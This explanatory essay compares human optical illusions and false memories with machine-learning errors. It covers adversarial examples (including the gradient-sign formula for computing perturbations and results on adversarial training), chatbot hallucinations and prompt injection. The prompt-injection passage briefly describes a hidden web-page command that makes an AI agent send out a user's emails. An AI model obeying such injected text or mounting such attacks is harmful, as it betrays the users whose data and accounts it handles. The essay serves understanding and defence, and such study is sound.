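# Human Illusions and False Memories as Analogies for Machine-Learning Errors

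## What is being compared, and what is the comparison meant to prove?

Machine-learning systems, programs that learn a task from examples, make mistakes that can look much like human ones. Writers on artificial intelligence have compared the altered pictures that fool image-recognition software with optical illusions, and the false statements of chatbots with the false memories of eyewitnesses. The comparison appears in philosophy journals, law reviews and the security announcements of AI companies, and writers draw quite different conclusions from it.

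An image-labeling program correctly identifies a picture of a panda with 57.7% confidence. After someone adds a pattern too faint for a human viewer to notice, the program labels the picture a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. The philosopher Cameron Buckner reproduces these well-known images in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors* (2021). In the human case, a person watches a film of a car accident, answers some questions about it, and later remembers broken glass that the film did not show. In both cases, a small intervention by someone else leads to a wrong answer despite good evidence. Whether the similarity goes deeper is an open question, and how deep it has to go depends on what one wants to conclude.

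### The machines and their errors

The program that mislabelled the panda is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units, or nodes, that pass numbers to one another along links. Each link has a weight, a number that determines how strongly one node affects the next. Training sets the weights automatically. For each example, a procedure compares the network's output with the desired output and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the difference. After millions of adjustments, the weights hold what the network has learned. "Deep" networks have many layers, from five to several hundred between input and output.

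A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of categories. An image classifier is a function *f* that takes the *m* numbers recording a picture's pixels and returns one of *k* labels. Many image classifiers learn from ImageNet, a collection of 14 million pictures that people sorted by hand into more than 20,000 categories. The confidence figures in the panda case are probabilities that the network assigns to its labels.

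A language model is a neural network that learns from a vast body of text to predict what comes next, and it writes by making such predictions one after another. A vision-language model takes both images and text and answers in text. Both work from a context, which is the text and images given to the model in the current conversation, including the user's question, earlier exchanges, and any attached document. Weights and context are easy to confuse in discussions of "memory", but a misleading sentence in the context can change a model's answer without changing its weights.

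An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered or built to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. The change added to the input is called the perturbation, and researchers usually limit it to a small amount per pixel, written ε. In the panda picture, the perturbation is smaller than 1/255 of the pixel range, too small for an ordinary 8-bit image file to record. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) corrects two common misunderstandings of the term. An adversarial example has to cause a mistake, but it does not have to be invisible, and the resulting answer does not have to differ from a human one. Either requirement would rule out adversarial examples for people by definition, because a change that alters what someone perceives is not imperceptible to that person, and human answers cannot differ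 from human answers.

A perceptual illusion is a systematic mismatch between how a thing looks and how it is, and it usually persists after the viewer knows the truth. A false memory is a recollection of an event or detail that did not occur, like the broken glass. Psychologists call it the misinformation effect when misleading information received after an event changes what people report about it.

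The last two errors on the list occur in language models. A hallucination is a fluent false statement that the model presents as fact, such as an invented court case. Some authors prefer the word "confabulation". In a prompt injection, someone places text in material that a model reads, and the model treats that text as an instruction. For instance, an attacker might hide a command in a web page that makes a visiting AI agent send out its user's emails.

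### Four uses of the comparison

The most familiar use of the comparison is to defend machines by arguing that people err too, so the error does not discredit the machine. Buckner makes a careful version of this argument. He considers four standard criticisms of deep networks, including the charge that adversarial examples expose them as a "Potemkin village" that holds up only on ordinary data. He replies that critics judge machines against an inflated picture of human performance, a bias he calls anthropofabulation, and that human minds have many of the same weaknesses when examined as closely. He wants to remove an objection, and does not claim to have shown that networks and minds are deeply alike.

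Using the comparison as an explanation is more ambitious, because it attributes both errors to the same cause. Josh Sohn and Jazmine Buckley, two attorneys writing in The Journal of Robotics, Artificial Intelligence & Law (2026), argue that a witness fills gaps in recall with what usually happens and adapts the story to the listener, while a language model produces what its algorithm predicts will satisfy the user. They reduce both problems to one of "inputs and outputs". A claim this general is hard to deny but does not explain much, because almost any system's output depends on its input.

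Research on vision offers a more specific hypothesis. Elsayed and colleagues note that adversarial pictures built to work under many conditions sometimes acquire features that people recognise. For example, a picture of a cat altered so that a classifier labels it a computer begins to look a little like a computer. This suggests that such alterations may carry real information about the wrong category, which people could also respond to. An experiment could refute this hypothesis, unlike the lawyers' claim.

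A third group of writers uses human error to predict that any capable system can be fooled. In December 2025, when OpenAI announced new defences for the agent in its Atlas web browser, it called prompt injection a long-term challenge and likened it to the ever-changing online scams that target people. Fortune (2025) quoted the company as saying that prompt injection, like scams and social engineering (tricking people into giving up access or information), is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

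OpenAI offered the scams as an analogy and did not claim that they prove anything about software. They could not, because a brain that can be fooled is only one example of a foolable system and doesn't show whether every capable system must be foolable. Elsayed and colleagues observe that if the human brain resisted some class of adversarial examples, this would be an existence proof that such a mechanism is possible, and engineers could hope to build one. If brains turn out to be vulnerable, they suggest, security research should "perhaps" put less effort into models that cannot be fooled and more into systems that stay secure even though some of their parts can be.

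That advice is already an example of the remaining use, remedy, which rests on the idea that whatever protects us from bad testimony will also protect us from bad output. Sohn and Buckley argue in the opposite direction, applying safeguards for AI to witnesses. After lawyers began filing briefs with precedents that ChatGPT had invented, several judges ordered attorneys to disclose which AI software they had used and to confirm that a human had checked the result. In two of these cases, *Mata v. Avianca* and *Wadsworth v. Walmart*, the attorneys gave the court the prompts they had typed. Lawyers face no comparable requirement when they prepare witnesses. One American court has barred lawyers from conferring with their clients during a deposition (sworn questioning before trial), and a party must hand over documents that refreshed a witness's memory, but conversations before the deposition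 stay private. Sohn and Buckley propose that lawyers attest to those conversations too.

### How an argument from analogy works

All four uses are arguments from analogy. Paul Bartha's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2013) describes the general form of such arguments. The source is known to resemble the target in certain respects and has some further feature, so the target plausibly has that feature or a similar one. The conclusion never follows with certainty, and often an analogy can show only that an idea is worth testing.

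Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science who wrote on models in the 1960s, sorted the properties compared in an analogy into three groups. The positive analogy consists of the properties that the two things share, the negative analogy of those they do not share, and the neutral analogy of those not yet known to be shared or not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* illustrates this with billiard balls as a model of gas molecules. Mass belongs to the positive analogy because both have it, and colour belongs to the negative analogy because only the balls have it. Whether molecules scatter off one another as billiard balls do belongs to the neutral analogy until physicists find out.

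Research can show whether an item in the neutral group is a similarity or a difference. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Niels Bohr's model of the atom, which matched hydrogen well but failed for atoms with more than one electron.

The same categories apply to the comparison between the panda and the broken glass. The positive analogy includes the outside intervention and the wrong answer. The negative analogy includes how the intervention is made, since the pattern added to the panda depends on the network's weights, and no questioner can read the equivalent numbers from a witness's brain. The effect of a warning might belong in the neutral analogy. If telling a witness to distrust the questioner helps, telling a language model to distrust a document might help too, but that has to be tested.

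Counting the entries to see which list is longer doesn't show how strong the analogy is, because resemblances are easy to find. John Stuart Mill came close to endorsing such a count when he held that every resemblance not known to be irrelevant adds some probability to the conclusion. Bartha borrows a counterexample from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. Among swans, "has the same colour as" obeys the same logical rules as "is congruent with" does among line segments. Swans of one colour tend to gather in groups, but this is no reason to infer anything about where congruent line segments are likely to be found.

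Hesse's answer was to require a causal connection, within the source, between the shared features and the feature one wants to infer. Bartha finds this slightly too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve features common to lightning and the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, and predicted that pointed metal rods, which attracted the fluid, would attract lightning also. He knew of no causal link between the twelve features and the thirteenth, and it was still a good argument. (He added: "Let the experiment be made.")

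Bartha therefore sets two broader conditions. First, the source must have a clear causal, statistical or mathematical connection between the shared features and the inferred one. Second, there must be reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the target, with no critical difference between source and target that would prevent it.

Applied to human and machine error, the argument looks like this:

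1. People make error E.
2. Machines make error F.
3. E and F are alike in respect R.
4. R is what matters for conclusion C.
5. So, plausibly, C.

Few people dispute the first two premises, and most writing on the subject is about the third. Bartha's conditions apply to the fourth, which authors tend to leave unstated. This is a problem because the four uses have different conclusions, and a similarity that supports one may be irrelevant to another.

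| Use | Conclusion C | Likeness R that C requires | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence | Making F does not show that the machine lacks the ability in question | E and F are both lapses that a system with the ability can have | Evidence that F occurs because the ability is missing |
| Explanation | E and F have the same cause | One mechanism, specific enough to test, produces both | A change that removes one error and leaves the other, though it acts on the supposed mechanism in both |
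| Prediction | Future machines will go on making F | E and F come from something no capable system can do without | A capable system, natural or artificial, that resists |
| Remedy | A safeguard against one error will work against the other | E and F respond to the same safeguard | A safeguard that relies on something only one side has |

A remedy for human error can also work for machine error even if brains and language models have nothing in common. For example, disclosing what went into an answer may help a judge whether the answer came from a witness or a chatbot. But a remedy may not carry over even when the errors look alike. Courts rely heavily on their impression of a witness's honesty and character, and Sohn and Buckley concede that a judge can form no such impression of a language model.

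An analogy that supports one conclusion can be mistaken for support for another. The Decoder, a news site that covers AI, objected on roughly these grounds to OpenAI's remark comparing prompt injection to scams. It argued that companies can train people to recognise social engineering, whereas fixing prompt injection is OpenAI's own job, and that equating the two shifts responsibility to users or suggests that it is acceptable for agents to fall for scams because humans do. Taken literally, OpenAI's sentence is a forecast, but The Decoder read it as a defence. Both readings are natural, but the defence would need a further premise about who ought to bear the losses, which no similarity between scams and prompt injection can establish.

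### Existence, frequency and cost

"Machines can be fooled, and so can people" conflates three claims. The first is that errors of a certain kind exist. The second is about how often they occur in ordinary use. The third is about how much effort, knowledge and access someone needs to cause one on purpose.

*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) defines an adversarial example as a picture *x̃* that the network labels wrongly, a very small distance ‖*x* − *x̃*‖ from a picture *x* that it labels correctly. The definition requires only that *x̃* exists, regardless of whether anyone will ever come across it.

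*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which first reported the phenomenon, shows that one of the three claims can be true when another is false. The researchers searched for the smallest change *r* that would make a classifier give the altered picture *x* + *r* a chosen wrong label. They succeeded with every picture they tried, on every network they studied, and got one network to label every picture in one set an ostrich. Yet the same networks did well on ordinary test pictures.

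"Intriguing properties of neural networks" offers a possible explanation for how a network can do well on a normal test set yet be fooled by adversarial examples that look almost the same. It suggests that adversarial examples may be distributed rather like the rational numbers. There is a rational number as close as you like to any point on the line, but a point picked at random will almost never be one. Similarly, there could be an adversarial example next to virtually every picture and almost none in a normal test set. The paper acknowledges that it is not known how often such inputs appear.

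Their measurements on handwritten digits show that random noise almost never produces the damaging changes that a computer search reliably finds. Deliberately chosen changes with an average size of 0.058 (on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1) made one small network misclassify every digit in the training set. Random noise of nearly twice that size, 0.1, caused no errors, and noise of 0.3 caused errors on 5% of the digits.

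Such a search normally requires the network's weights, but an attacker can sometimes prepare the attack on one network and use it on another. Szegedy and colleagues took the changes they had computed for one network and enlarged them to a size of 0.1. The altered digits also fooled a second network, trained on entirely different examples, 43% of the time. Random noise of the same size fooled it 2.7% of the time.

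Claims about human errors also need to be sorted by whether they concern the existence of errors, how common they are, or how easily someone can produce them. DNA evidence has shown that eyewitnesses helped to convict innocent defendants, so serious errors of memory exist outside the laboratory. Exonerations do not establish what share of all testimony is wrong, since nobody checks most testimony against DNA. A lawyer may well alter a witness's recollection while preparing a case, but the lawyer relies on experience and guesswork and has no procedure for computing which sentence will do it. Elsayed and colleagues noted in 2018 that known illusions generally do not resemble small changes to natural images. A drawing can fool nearly everyone who looks at it without providing a method for turning an arbitrary photograph into an illusion.

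Many exchanges about AI failure go wrong at this point. Suppose a critic objects that a sticker on a stop sign could make an automated car read it as a speed limit sign, an attack Buckner also mentions, and a defender replies that human drivers misread signs all the time. The defender may be right about how often people misread signs, but the critic was talking about how much harm the error could do.

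OpenAI's forecast has a related weakness as a guide to action. "Never fully solved" could describe an attack that works half the time or one that works once in ten million attempts. Online fraud has never been fully solved either, and people bank online because the losses are tolerable. Anyone deciding whether to give an AI agent access to a bank account would want to know how often attacks succeed and how much they cost to mount, and the comparison with scams provides neither figure.

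## Are adversarial examples and illusions the same kind of error?

Adversarial examples and illusions are alike in that both can occur when a regularity fails. Image classifiers and human vision rely on such regularities to do well in ordinary conditions. But the mechanisms differ. In the best-understood illusions, the visual system discounts weak evidence in favour of what is usual, whereas a network shown an adversarial example gives full weight to thousands of pieces of evidence that are each too weak for a person to notice.

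### Computing an adversarial example

Making one pixel slightly redder slightly changes the probabilities that a classifier assigns to its labels. Calculus gives the size and direction of this change for every pixel at once, as a list of numbers called the gradient. Training also uses a gradient, but to adjust the weights so that the error on a fixed picture falls, whereas an attacker changes the pixels and leaves the weights alone.

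*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) describes the two usual aims of an adversarial attack. An untargeted attack lowers the probability of the correct label, and any wrong label counts as success. A targeted attack raises the probability of one wrong label chosen by the attacker. In both cases, a pixel can normally move up or down from its original value by at most ε. Papers that rescale pixel values from 0–255 to 0–1 write this limit as a fraction such as 4/255.

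The first attacks were slow. The search that Szegedy and colleagues used in 2013 had to try, for each picture, different balances between keeping the change small and reaching the target label. A year later Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the search with a single step:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here η is the perturbation, x the picture, y its correct label, θ the network's weights, and J the loss that training reduces. The formula uses only the signs of the gradient, so each pixel changes by ε in the direction that raises the loss. This one step made the network classify the panda as a gibbon. On handwritten digits, with ε = 0.25 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, it made one network misclassify 89.4% of the images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers. A change that large is visible, but people can still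 read the digits easily.

### Why tiny changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they are too linear, whereas early speculation had blamed their extreme nonlinearity. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, and that alone makes it vulnerable if it has enough inputs. Deep networks contain many nearly linear parts because such parts are easier to train.

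Suppose a linear model classifies 100-by-100 grey pictures, with one input for each of the 10,000 pixels. Every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. A positive score means "cat" and a negative score means "dog". An attacker moves every pixel by 0.02, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative. Each change adds 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002 to the score, so together they raise it by 10,000 × 0.0002 = 2.0. In general the shift is ε*mn*, where ε is the most any pixel may change, *m* is the average size of a weight and *n* is the number of inputs. Because ε stays the same however many pixels there are, the shift grows with *n*.

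If a coin toss instead decides whether each pixel goes up or down by 0.02, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical shift is 0.0002 × √10,000 = 0.02, a hundredth of what the attacker achieved. This is why random noise did far less harm than computed changes in the digit experiments of Szegedy and colleagues.

Goodfellow and colleagues also attacked a real linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s, raising its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. The pattern they added to the images is a map of the signs of the model's weights, and nobody looking at it would guess it had to do with 3s and 7s.

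Their account also replaces the comparison with the rational numbers, in which adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets scattered everywhere. If the linear account is right, an attack's success depends on the direction in which the pixels move. When Goodfellow and colleagues kept moving a digit further in the direction of the attack, the network's answer stayed wrong over a wide range. The importance of direction would help explain why attacks transfer between models, because networks that learn the same task end up with similar weights, and a direction that causes errors in one tends to cause errors in another. When a deep network and a simple linear classifier both misclassified an altered digit, they gave the same wrong label 84.6% of the time, although nine wrong labels were possible. A third network of a less linear type matched the deep one in only 54.3% of such cases, and Goodfellow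 and colleagues concede that linearity does not account for every shared mistake.

### Evidence that people do not use

The linear account does not explain why training would produce such weights. One possible answer is that they classify ordinary pictures well. In the cat-and-dog model, suppose each pixel is measured from its value in the average picture. Cat pictures differ from that average by 0.005 per pixel in the direction of the weight, dog pictures differ by the same amount in the opposite direction, and pixels otherwise vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.25. A single pixel then identifies the animal correctly 50.8% of the time, barely better than chance. But cats' scores average +0.5 and dogs' average −0.5, each with a standard deviation of only 0.25, so the model is right 97.7% of the time when it combines all the pixels. The attacker's shift of 2.0 moves an average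 cat from +0.5 to −1.5, further to the dog side than practically any real dog, so the model gives the wrong label with very high confidence.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that real networks rely on evidence of this kind. They define a feature as any function *f* that takes a picture *x* and returns a number. The label *y* is +1 or −1, and a feature is useful if the average of *y* · *f*(*x*) is above zero, meaning that its value correlates with the label. It is robustly useful if that average stays above zero after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to every picture. For the score in the cat-and-dog model, the average is +0.5 before the attack and −1.5 after it, so the score is useful but not robustly useful.

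"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" tested whether adversarial perturbations carry real information about categories. The researchers used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. They perturbed each photograph to make a trained network classify it as a randomly chosen category, then relabelled it with that category. To a person, the resulting pictures look mislabelled, with dogs called ships and frogs called trucks. A new network trained only on these pictures got 63.3% right on ordinary photographs with correct labels, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training. In a harsher version, the researchers moved each category to one fixed wrong category, so that everything a person could see in the training pictures pointed consistently to the wrong answer. The network still got 43.7% right. It could only have learned this from the perturbations,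 so they must carry real information about the categories.

On this view, the classifier relies on evidence that does help predict the label, and the assumption that such small changes shouldn't matter comes from people. Ilyas and colleagues therefore call adversarial examples a "fundamentally *human* phenomenon".

They allowed that some adversarial examples might have another cause, and later work found some that do. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the mislabelling experiment and got similar results (62.0% and 33.4% in its two versions). They then built attacks designed to fool one network but not other copies trained from different random starting points. A new network trained on these pictures learned almost nothing, scoring 11.3% and 7.8%. The non-transferring examples were also fragile. After mild flips, crops, rotations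 and colour changes, 85.7% of them went back to the correct label, whereas 95.1% of ordinary adversarial examples kept the wrong one. Crawford and colleagues call the fragile kind "adversarial bugs", blind spots specific to one set of weights. With ε at 3/255, about 40% of successful attacks on an undefended network had little effect on the other copies, but at 8/255 almost none were of this kind.

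The features may also be less alien than they look. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird (2021)* argues that some patterns that look meaningless on their own are entangled with others that people do recognise. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction (2020)* asks whether we would use these features ourselves if we could recognise them, since we may only lack the acuity to see them or the ability to grasp patterns spread across a whole image. Veerabadran and colleagues found that people's choices do shift slightly in the direction of the attack. If our perceptual limits are the only obstacle, a classifier and a person differ partly in which evidence they can detect, and it would be wrong to describe the classifier as simply malfunctioning.

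### Training against attacks

The standard defence is adversarial training, which computes new adversarial examples against the current weights throughout training and trains the network on them with their correct labels. In digit experiments by Goodfellow and colleagues, this cut the error rate under attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left the error rate at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the noise, because random changes mostly cancel out and give the network little to learn from.

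Modern versions work on much harder pictures. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, list four strong ImageNet classifiers that were adversarially trained with ε = 4/255. On a sample of 1,000 images, the best of them, Swin-L, labels 79.7% correctly when the images are unaltered and 62.3% under AutoAttack, a standard battery of attacks, at the same ε. The weakest, ResNet-101, drops from 71.0% to 42.2%. Changes of less than 2% of the pixel range therefore still make Swin-L mislabel about 22% of the pictures it would otherwise get right.

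Under attack at ε = 3/255, the undefended CIFAR-10 network of Crawford and colleagues was only 3.7% accurate, while its adversarially trained counterpart was 83.2% accurate. The defended network was about six points less accurate on ordinary pictures, and its accuracy under attack fell to 14.2% at ε = 16/255.

### Illusions as inference

The leading account of many illusions dates from the 1860s, when the German scientist Hermann von Helmholtz described perception as unconscious inference. The image on the retina doesn't determine what is out there, since a small object nearby and a large one far away can cast the same image. The brain has to fill in the rest from experience. Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012) includes an account of how Helmholtz compared this to a syllogism. The major premise is a collection of experiences long out of consciousness,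 the minor premise is the present sensation, and the conclusion is what we see, which is a guess that may be wrong.

In *Knowledge in perception and illusion*, the psychologist Richard Gregory (1997) compares perceptions to scientific hypotheses and treats many illusions as knowledge applied where it does not fit. His best example is a hollow mask, which from the inside looks like a normal face that sticks out, even though the shading and the slightly different views of the two eyes both indicate a hollow. Nearly every face we meet sticks out, and our expectation that this one will too overrides this evidence. The effect weakens when the mask is upside down. Within about a metre, the mask looks hollow because the two eyes supply better evidence of depth.

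Not all illusions work like this. Gregory tentatively divides illusions into those that come from knowledge and those with a physical cause, either in the light on its way to the eye or in the nerve signals. After-images come almost entirely from the local loss of light-sensitive pigment in the retina. He also puts the café wall illusion in the physical group. Its rows of staggered dark and light tiles make parallel lines look like wedges, and the effect vanishes if the mortar between the tiles is brighter than the light tiles or darker than the dark ones. A rival school, the followers of J. J. Gibson, held that vision needs little or no stored knowledge. Gregory remarks that Gibson generally denied the phenomena of illusion.

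*Motion illusions as optimal percepts* (Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson, 2002) makes the inference account precise enough to test. Its model observer assumes that measurements of motion are noisy and that slow motions are more common than fast ones. The model expresses the second assumption as a prior, a probability distribution over velocities before any evidence comes in, that peaks at zero. It then uses Bayes' rule to combine the prior and the measurement into an estimate.

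For motion along a single line, with bell-shaped distributions for both prior and noise, the rule is short. If the prior has mean 0 and standard deviation *s*, and the measurement *m* has standard deviation σ, then

estimate = *m* × *s*² / (*s*² + σ²)

Suppose *s* is 4 and the measured speed is 10. For a clear, high-contrast pattern with σ = 2, the estimate is 10 × 16/20 = 8. For a faint pattern, the measurement is less certain, so with σ = 4 the estimate is 10 × 16/32 = 5. The faint pattern looks slower even though the measured speed is the same.

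People do see low-contrast patterns as slower, and Weiss and colleagues suggest this may be why drivers tend to speed up in fog. The same assumptions explain why a thin rhombus moving horizontally appears to move horizontally at high contrast but diagonally at low contrast, while a fat one appears to move horizontally at both. Earlier theories needed different rules for different figures. The model has one adjustable number, the ratio of σ to *s*, and varying it a hundredfold did not change the general pattern of its predictions for the rhombus. *Slow and Smooth*, which presents a version of the same theory, also attributes a seemingly complex set of motion illusions to a single strategy.

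The model's weak point is its prior, the assumption that slow motions are more common. Weiss and colleagues admit they had no direct evidence for this, or for the form they assumed measurement noise takes. They also set the adjustable number by hand for each experiment, and the simple version of the model gets some details wrong, such as how perceived speed depends on overall contrast. Still, the model fits many different displays, which is good reason to take it seriously.

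### Why the bias is worth having

A rule that makes things look slower than they are lowers average error when the prior is right. Suppose that true velocities follow the prior, with a standard deviation of 4, and that σ is also 4. An observer who reports the measurement unchanged has an average squared error of σ² = 16. The Bayesian observer reports half the measurement. This adds an error of half the true velocity, which averages 0.25 × 16 = 4 when squared, and halves the noise, which contributes another 0.25 × 16 = 4. The total is 8, half the first observer's average squared error.

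This bias makes estimates less accurate for fast objects. At a true speed of 10, the Bayesian observer's average squared error is 25 + 4 = 29, compared with 16 for the unbiased estimate. But the biased estimate has the smaller average squared error at every speed below about 6.9, and under this prior about 92% of motions are slower than that. The benefit can disappear if the prior is wrong. If velocities had a standard deviation of 12, the same halving rule would produce an average squared error of 40.

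The comparison with classifiers partly holds here. The cat-and-dog model's weights also reduce average error on ordinary inputs, and the model also does badly on inputs chosen to make it fail. Both illusions and adversarial errors can occur without faulty learning.

More evidence, however, affects the two errors differently. A sharper view of the moving pattern reduces σ and brings the estimate closer to the true speed. If the cat-and-dog model gets four times as many pixels of the same quality, its accuracy on ordinary pictures rises from 97.7% to more than 99.99%, but an attacker still has to change each pixel by only 0.005 to cancel an average cat's lead. So the two errors cannot both come from relying on too little evidence, because more evidence removes only the illusion.

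Adversarial training, the usual remedy for adversarial examples, resembles the cause of the motion illusion. In a simplified mathematical model, Ilyas and colleagues show that it acts like a prior over what the classifier learns. In effect, it adds uncertainty to the fragile features, so the classifier relies on them less, much as the model observer relies less on a faint pattern. The visual system's prior therefore causes the illusion, while adversarial examples arise partly because the network lacks a prior. The parallel is imperfect because the prior for slow motion improves average performance, while the defended CIFAR-10 network lost accuracy on ordinary pictures.

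### Are illusions out-of-distribution errors?

Machine-learning researchers call an input out of distribution when it is unlike the data a model was trained on. In online discussions of AI, some people have argued that optical illusions are the biological visual system's errors on such inputs. They say the visual system learns to depend on certain assumptions from ordinary scenes, and an illusion is a scene that breaks one of them.

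Hollow masks fit this description well, as does the Ames window, a trapezoid cut to look like a rectangular window seen at an angle. It seems to change size and shape as it turns. Networks also give confident answers to inputs far from their training data. When Goodfellow and colleagues fed random noise to a digit classifier, it assigned more than 50% probability to some digit in 98.35% of cases, with an average confidence of 92.8%.

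The claim fails as a general theory of illusions, because some illusions occur in ordinary conditions. Fog is a familiar environment for people, and any sufficiently bright light leaves an after-image. The model observer underestimates speeds even when its prior matches the world exactly, so its error cannot come from a mismatch between past experience and the present scene.

The label "out of distribution" does not fit adversarial examples neatly either. A cat picture with the faint statistical marks of a dog is out of distribution in the sense that the combination is unusual. But if Ilyas and colleagues are right, the marks are common in the training data, and the network responds to them because it learned them well. The label also covers so many different cases that knowing two errors share it helps little in predicting anything else about them. For example, knowing why a hollow mask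 looks convex does not help an engineer work out which pixels to change to fool a network.

Sceptics in those discussions objected that an attacker can push a picture towards almost any wrong label, while each illusion produces one particular error that makes sense afterwards. The motion model supports the point about illusions, since weaker evidence always pulls the estimate towards zero, and no value of σ or *s* would make a faint pattern look faster. The sceptics also said that people catch illusions easily, while some adversarial inputs are very hard to detect. The defenders fairly replied that we know only about the illusions somebody has noticed.

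Another of their answers does less well. Defenders suggested that adversarial pictures are mostly peculiar to one model and stop working when someone rotates or crops them, much as an illusion may vanish when we move around. That describes the adversarial bugs of Crawford and colleagues, but 95.1% of the ordinary attacks they tested survived such changes. (They used a fairly large ε of 16/255, and the network had met the same kinds of change in training.)

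Some illusions may be correct judgments about something other than what the viewer was asked. In the checker-shadow illusion, two squares of a drawn chessboard have the same shade of grey on the page, but the one in shadow looks lighter. That is right about the paint on the depicted board, because a surface that sends out the same light from within a shadow must be paler. It is wrong only about the ink on the page. Something similar may hold for a classifier. Training rewards it for predicting which label goes with a set of pixels, and by that standard "dog" can be a sensible label for a cat picture full of statistical patterns typical of dog pictures. This partly excuses the learning procedure, but the label is still wrong for anyone who needs the classifier to find cats.

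### Finding the error and noticing it

Attackers calculate adversarial examples, and with white-box access (full knowledge of the model's weights) they can do so for practically any picture. Nobody can do the equivalent for a brain. The closest thing in illusion research is an equation by Weiss and colleagues that predicts the perceived velocity of a moving image, and so could guide a search for the most misleading images. But it describes observers in general with one adjustable number, covers only simple motion, and doesn't let experimenters choose which error to produce.

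Illusions are known to persist after people learn the truth. The mask still looks convex to people who know that it is hollow, and even to people who know why they see it that way. Gregory concludes that conceptual and perceptual knowledge are largely separate. He considers this useful because perception must work in a fraction of a second, and because we would be blind to the unexpected if belief controlled what we saw. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn called this independence cognitive impenetrability. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Unconscious Inference*, people can consciously examine the finished scene using a separate store of knowledge, but they cannot consciously influence the processing that produced it.

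An adversarial example persists too, but only because the same pixels and the same weights always give the same output. An ordinary image classifier has no second store of knowledge that could conflict with the first, and it cannot be told that the picture still shows a panda. Retraining can correct the error, but that is more like practice than like being told. The persistence of both errors is therefore little evidence of a common cause. The comparison makes more sense for vision-language models, which can at least be warned in words.

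Because seeing and knowing are separate, people have a way to catch the error. Gregory suggests defining an illusion as a systematic discrepancy from simple measurements made with rulers, photometers or clocks, and a person who suspects an illusion can take such a measurement. Without that suspicion, the person may notice nothing wrong, like the driver in fog. The digit classifier's 97.6% confidence didn't signal its errors either, and even after adversarial training the network was 81.4% confident in its remaining mistakes. Goodfellow and colleagues found much lower confidence in a type of network that responds only to inputs close to a stored pattern. It misread 55.4% of the altered digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on unaltered digits, so a user could have set the doubtful cases aside. However, such networks cope poorly with ordinary variation.

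The two errors also have different standards of truth. For an illusion of length or speed, the standard is a physical measurement, such as a ruler reading, that doesn't depend on anyone's eyes. For an adversarial example, it is normally the label that people give the picture, so the standard itself depends on human vision. A critic who cites the panda example assumes that people label the picture correctly, which is reasonable for a panda but less so for blurred or ambiguous pictures.

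Most illusions fool most people, and an adversarial example made for one network can fool others, perhaps for similar reasons. People share most illusions because they grow up seeing similar things, such as convex faces, although Weiss and colleagues note that the strength of the motion illusions varies substantially from person to person. Networks trained on similar pictures learn similar features. Ilyas and colleagues found that the network designs that learned most from their mislabelled pictures were also the ones the original attacks fooled most often.

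Illusions and adversarial examples differ in how they carry over from one image to the next. Anyone can apply the recipe for an illusion, such as lowering the contrast of a moving pattern, to new material that meets its conditions, but an attacker usually computes a new perturbation for every picture. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks (2025)* describes exceptions called "universal" perturbations, which are single patterns that mislead several models on many different inputs. Even these work by changing pixels in directions that affect the networks' outputs, and a person looking at the pattern could not tell what assumption it exploits.

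## Do the images that fool machines also fool people?

Since 2018, several groups have shown people adversarial examples, which are images computed to fool neural networks. The results range from no effect to a change in about nine out of ten answers, and they depend heavily on which network the researchers used to compute the images and what they asked people to do. The task matters because a perturbation can shift people's choices slightly without fooling them into calling a dog a cat.

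### Glimpses of altered pictures

In the 2018 experiment by Elsayed and colleagues, 38 people pressed buttons to sort photographs as cat or dog, spider or snake, or broccoli or cabbage, with one pair per session. Each photograph appeared for 63 or 71 milliseconds before a rapid series of ten high-contrast patterns replaced it. At this speed people make mistakes even with ordinary photographs, so a weak influence can show up as extra errors. A short glimpse also leaves the brain little time to send signals back from later stages of visual processing to earlier ones. This made the comparison with the study's networks more equal, because they only pass signals forward.

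Nobody could compute a perturbation against the participants' brains, so the researchers hoped that perturbations that fooled networks would also fool people. They computed each perturbation against ten networks and, for the main test, kept only pictures that fooled all ten. They also gave each network an extra first layer that blurs a picture away from its centre, roughly as the eye does. The perturbations were visible at ε = 32 on a scale of 0 to 255, but people with enough time could generally still recognise the object.

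Any noise of this strength might make a photograph harder to recognise, so as a control the researchers turned each perturbation upside down before adding it to the same photograph. The flipped noise has the same amount and texture but no longer lines up with the picture. On two networks that were not used in the search, the unflipped attacks succeeded 57% to 89% of the time, while the flipped ones changed the answer in at most about 1.5% of cases.

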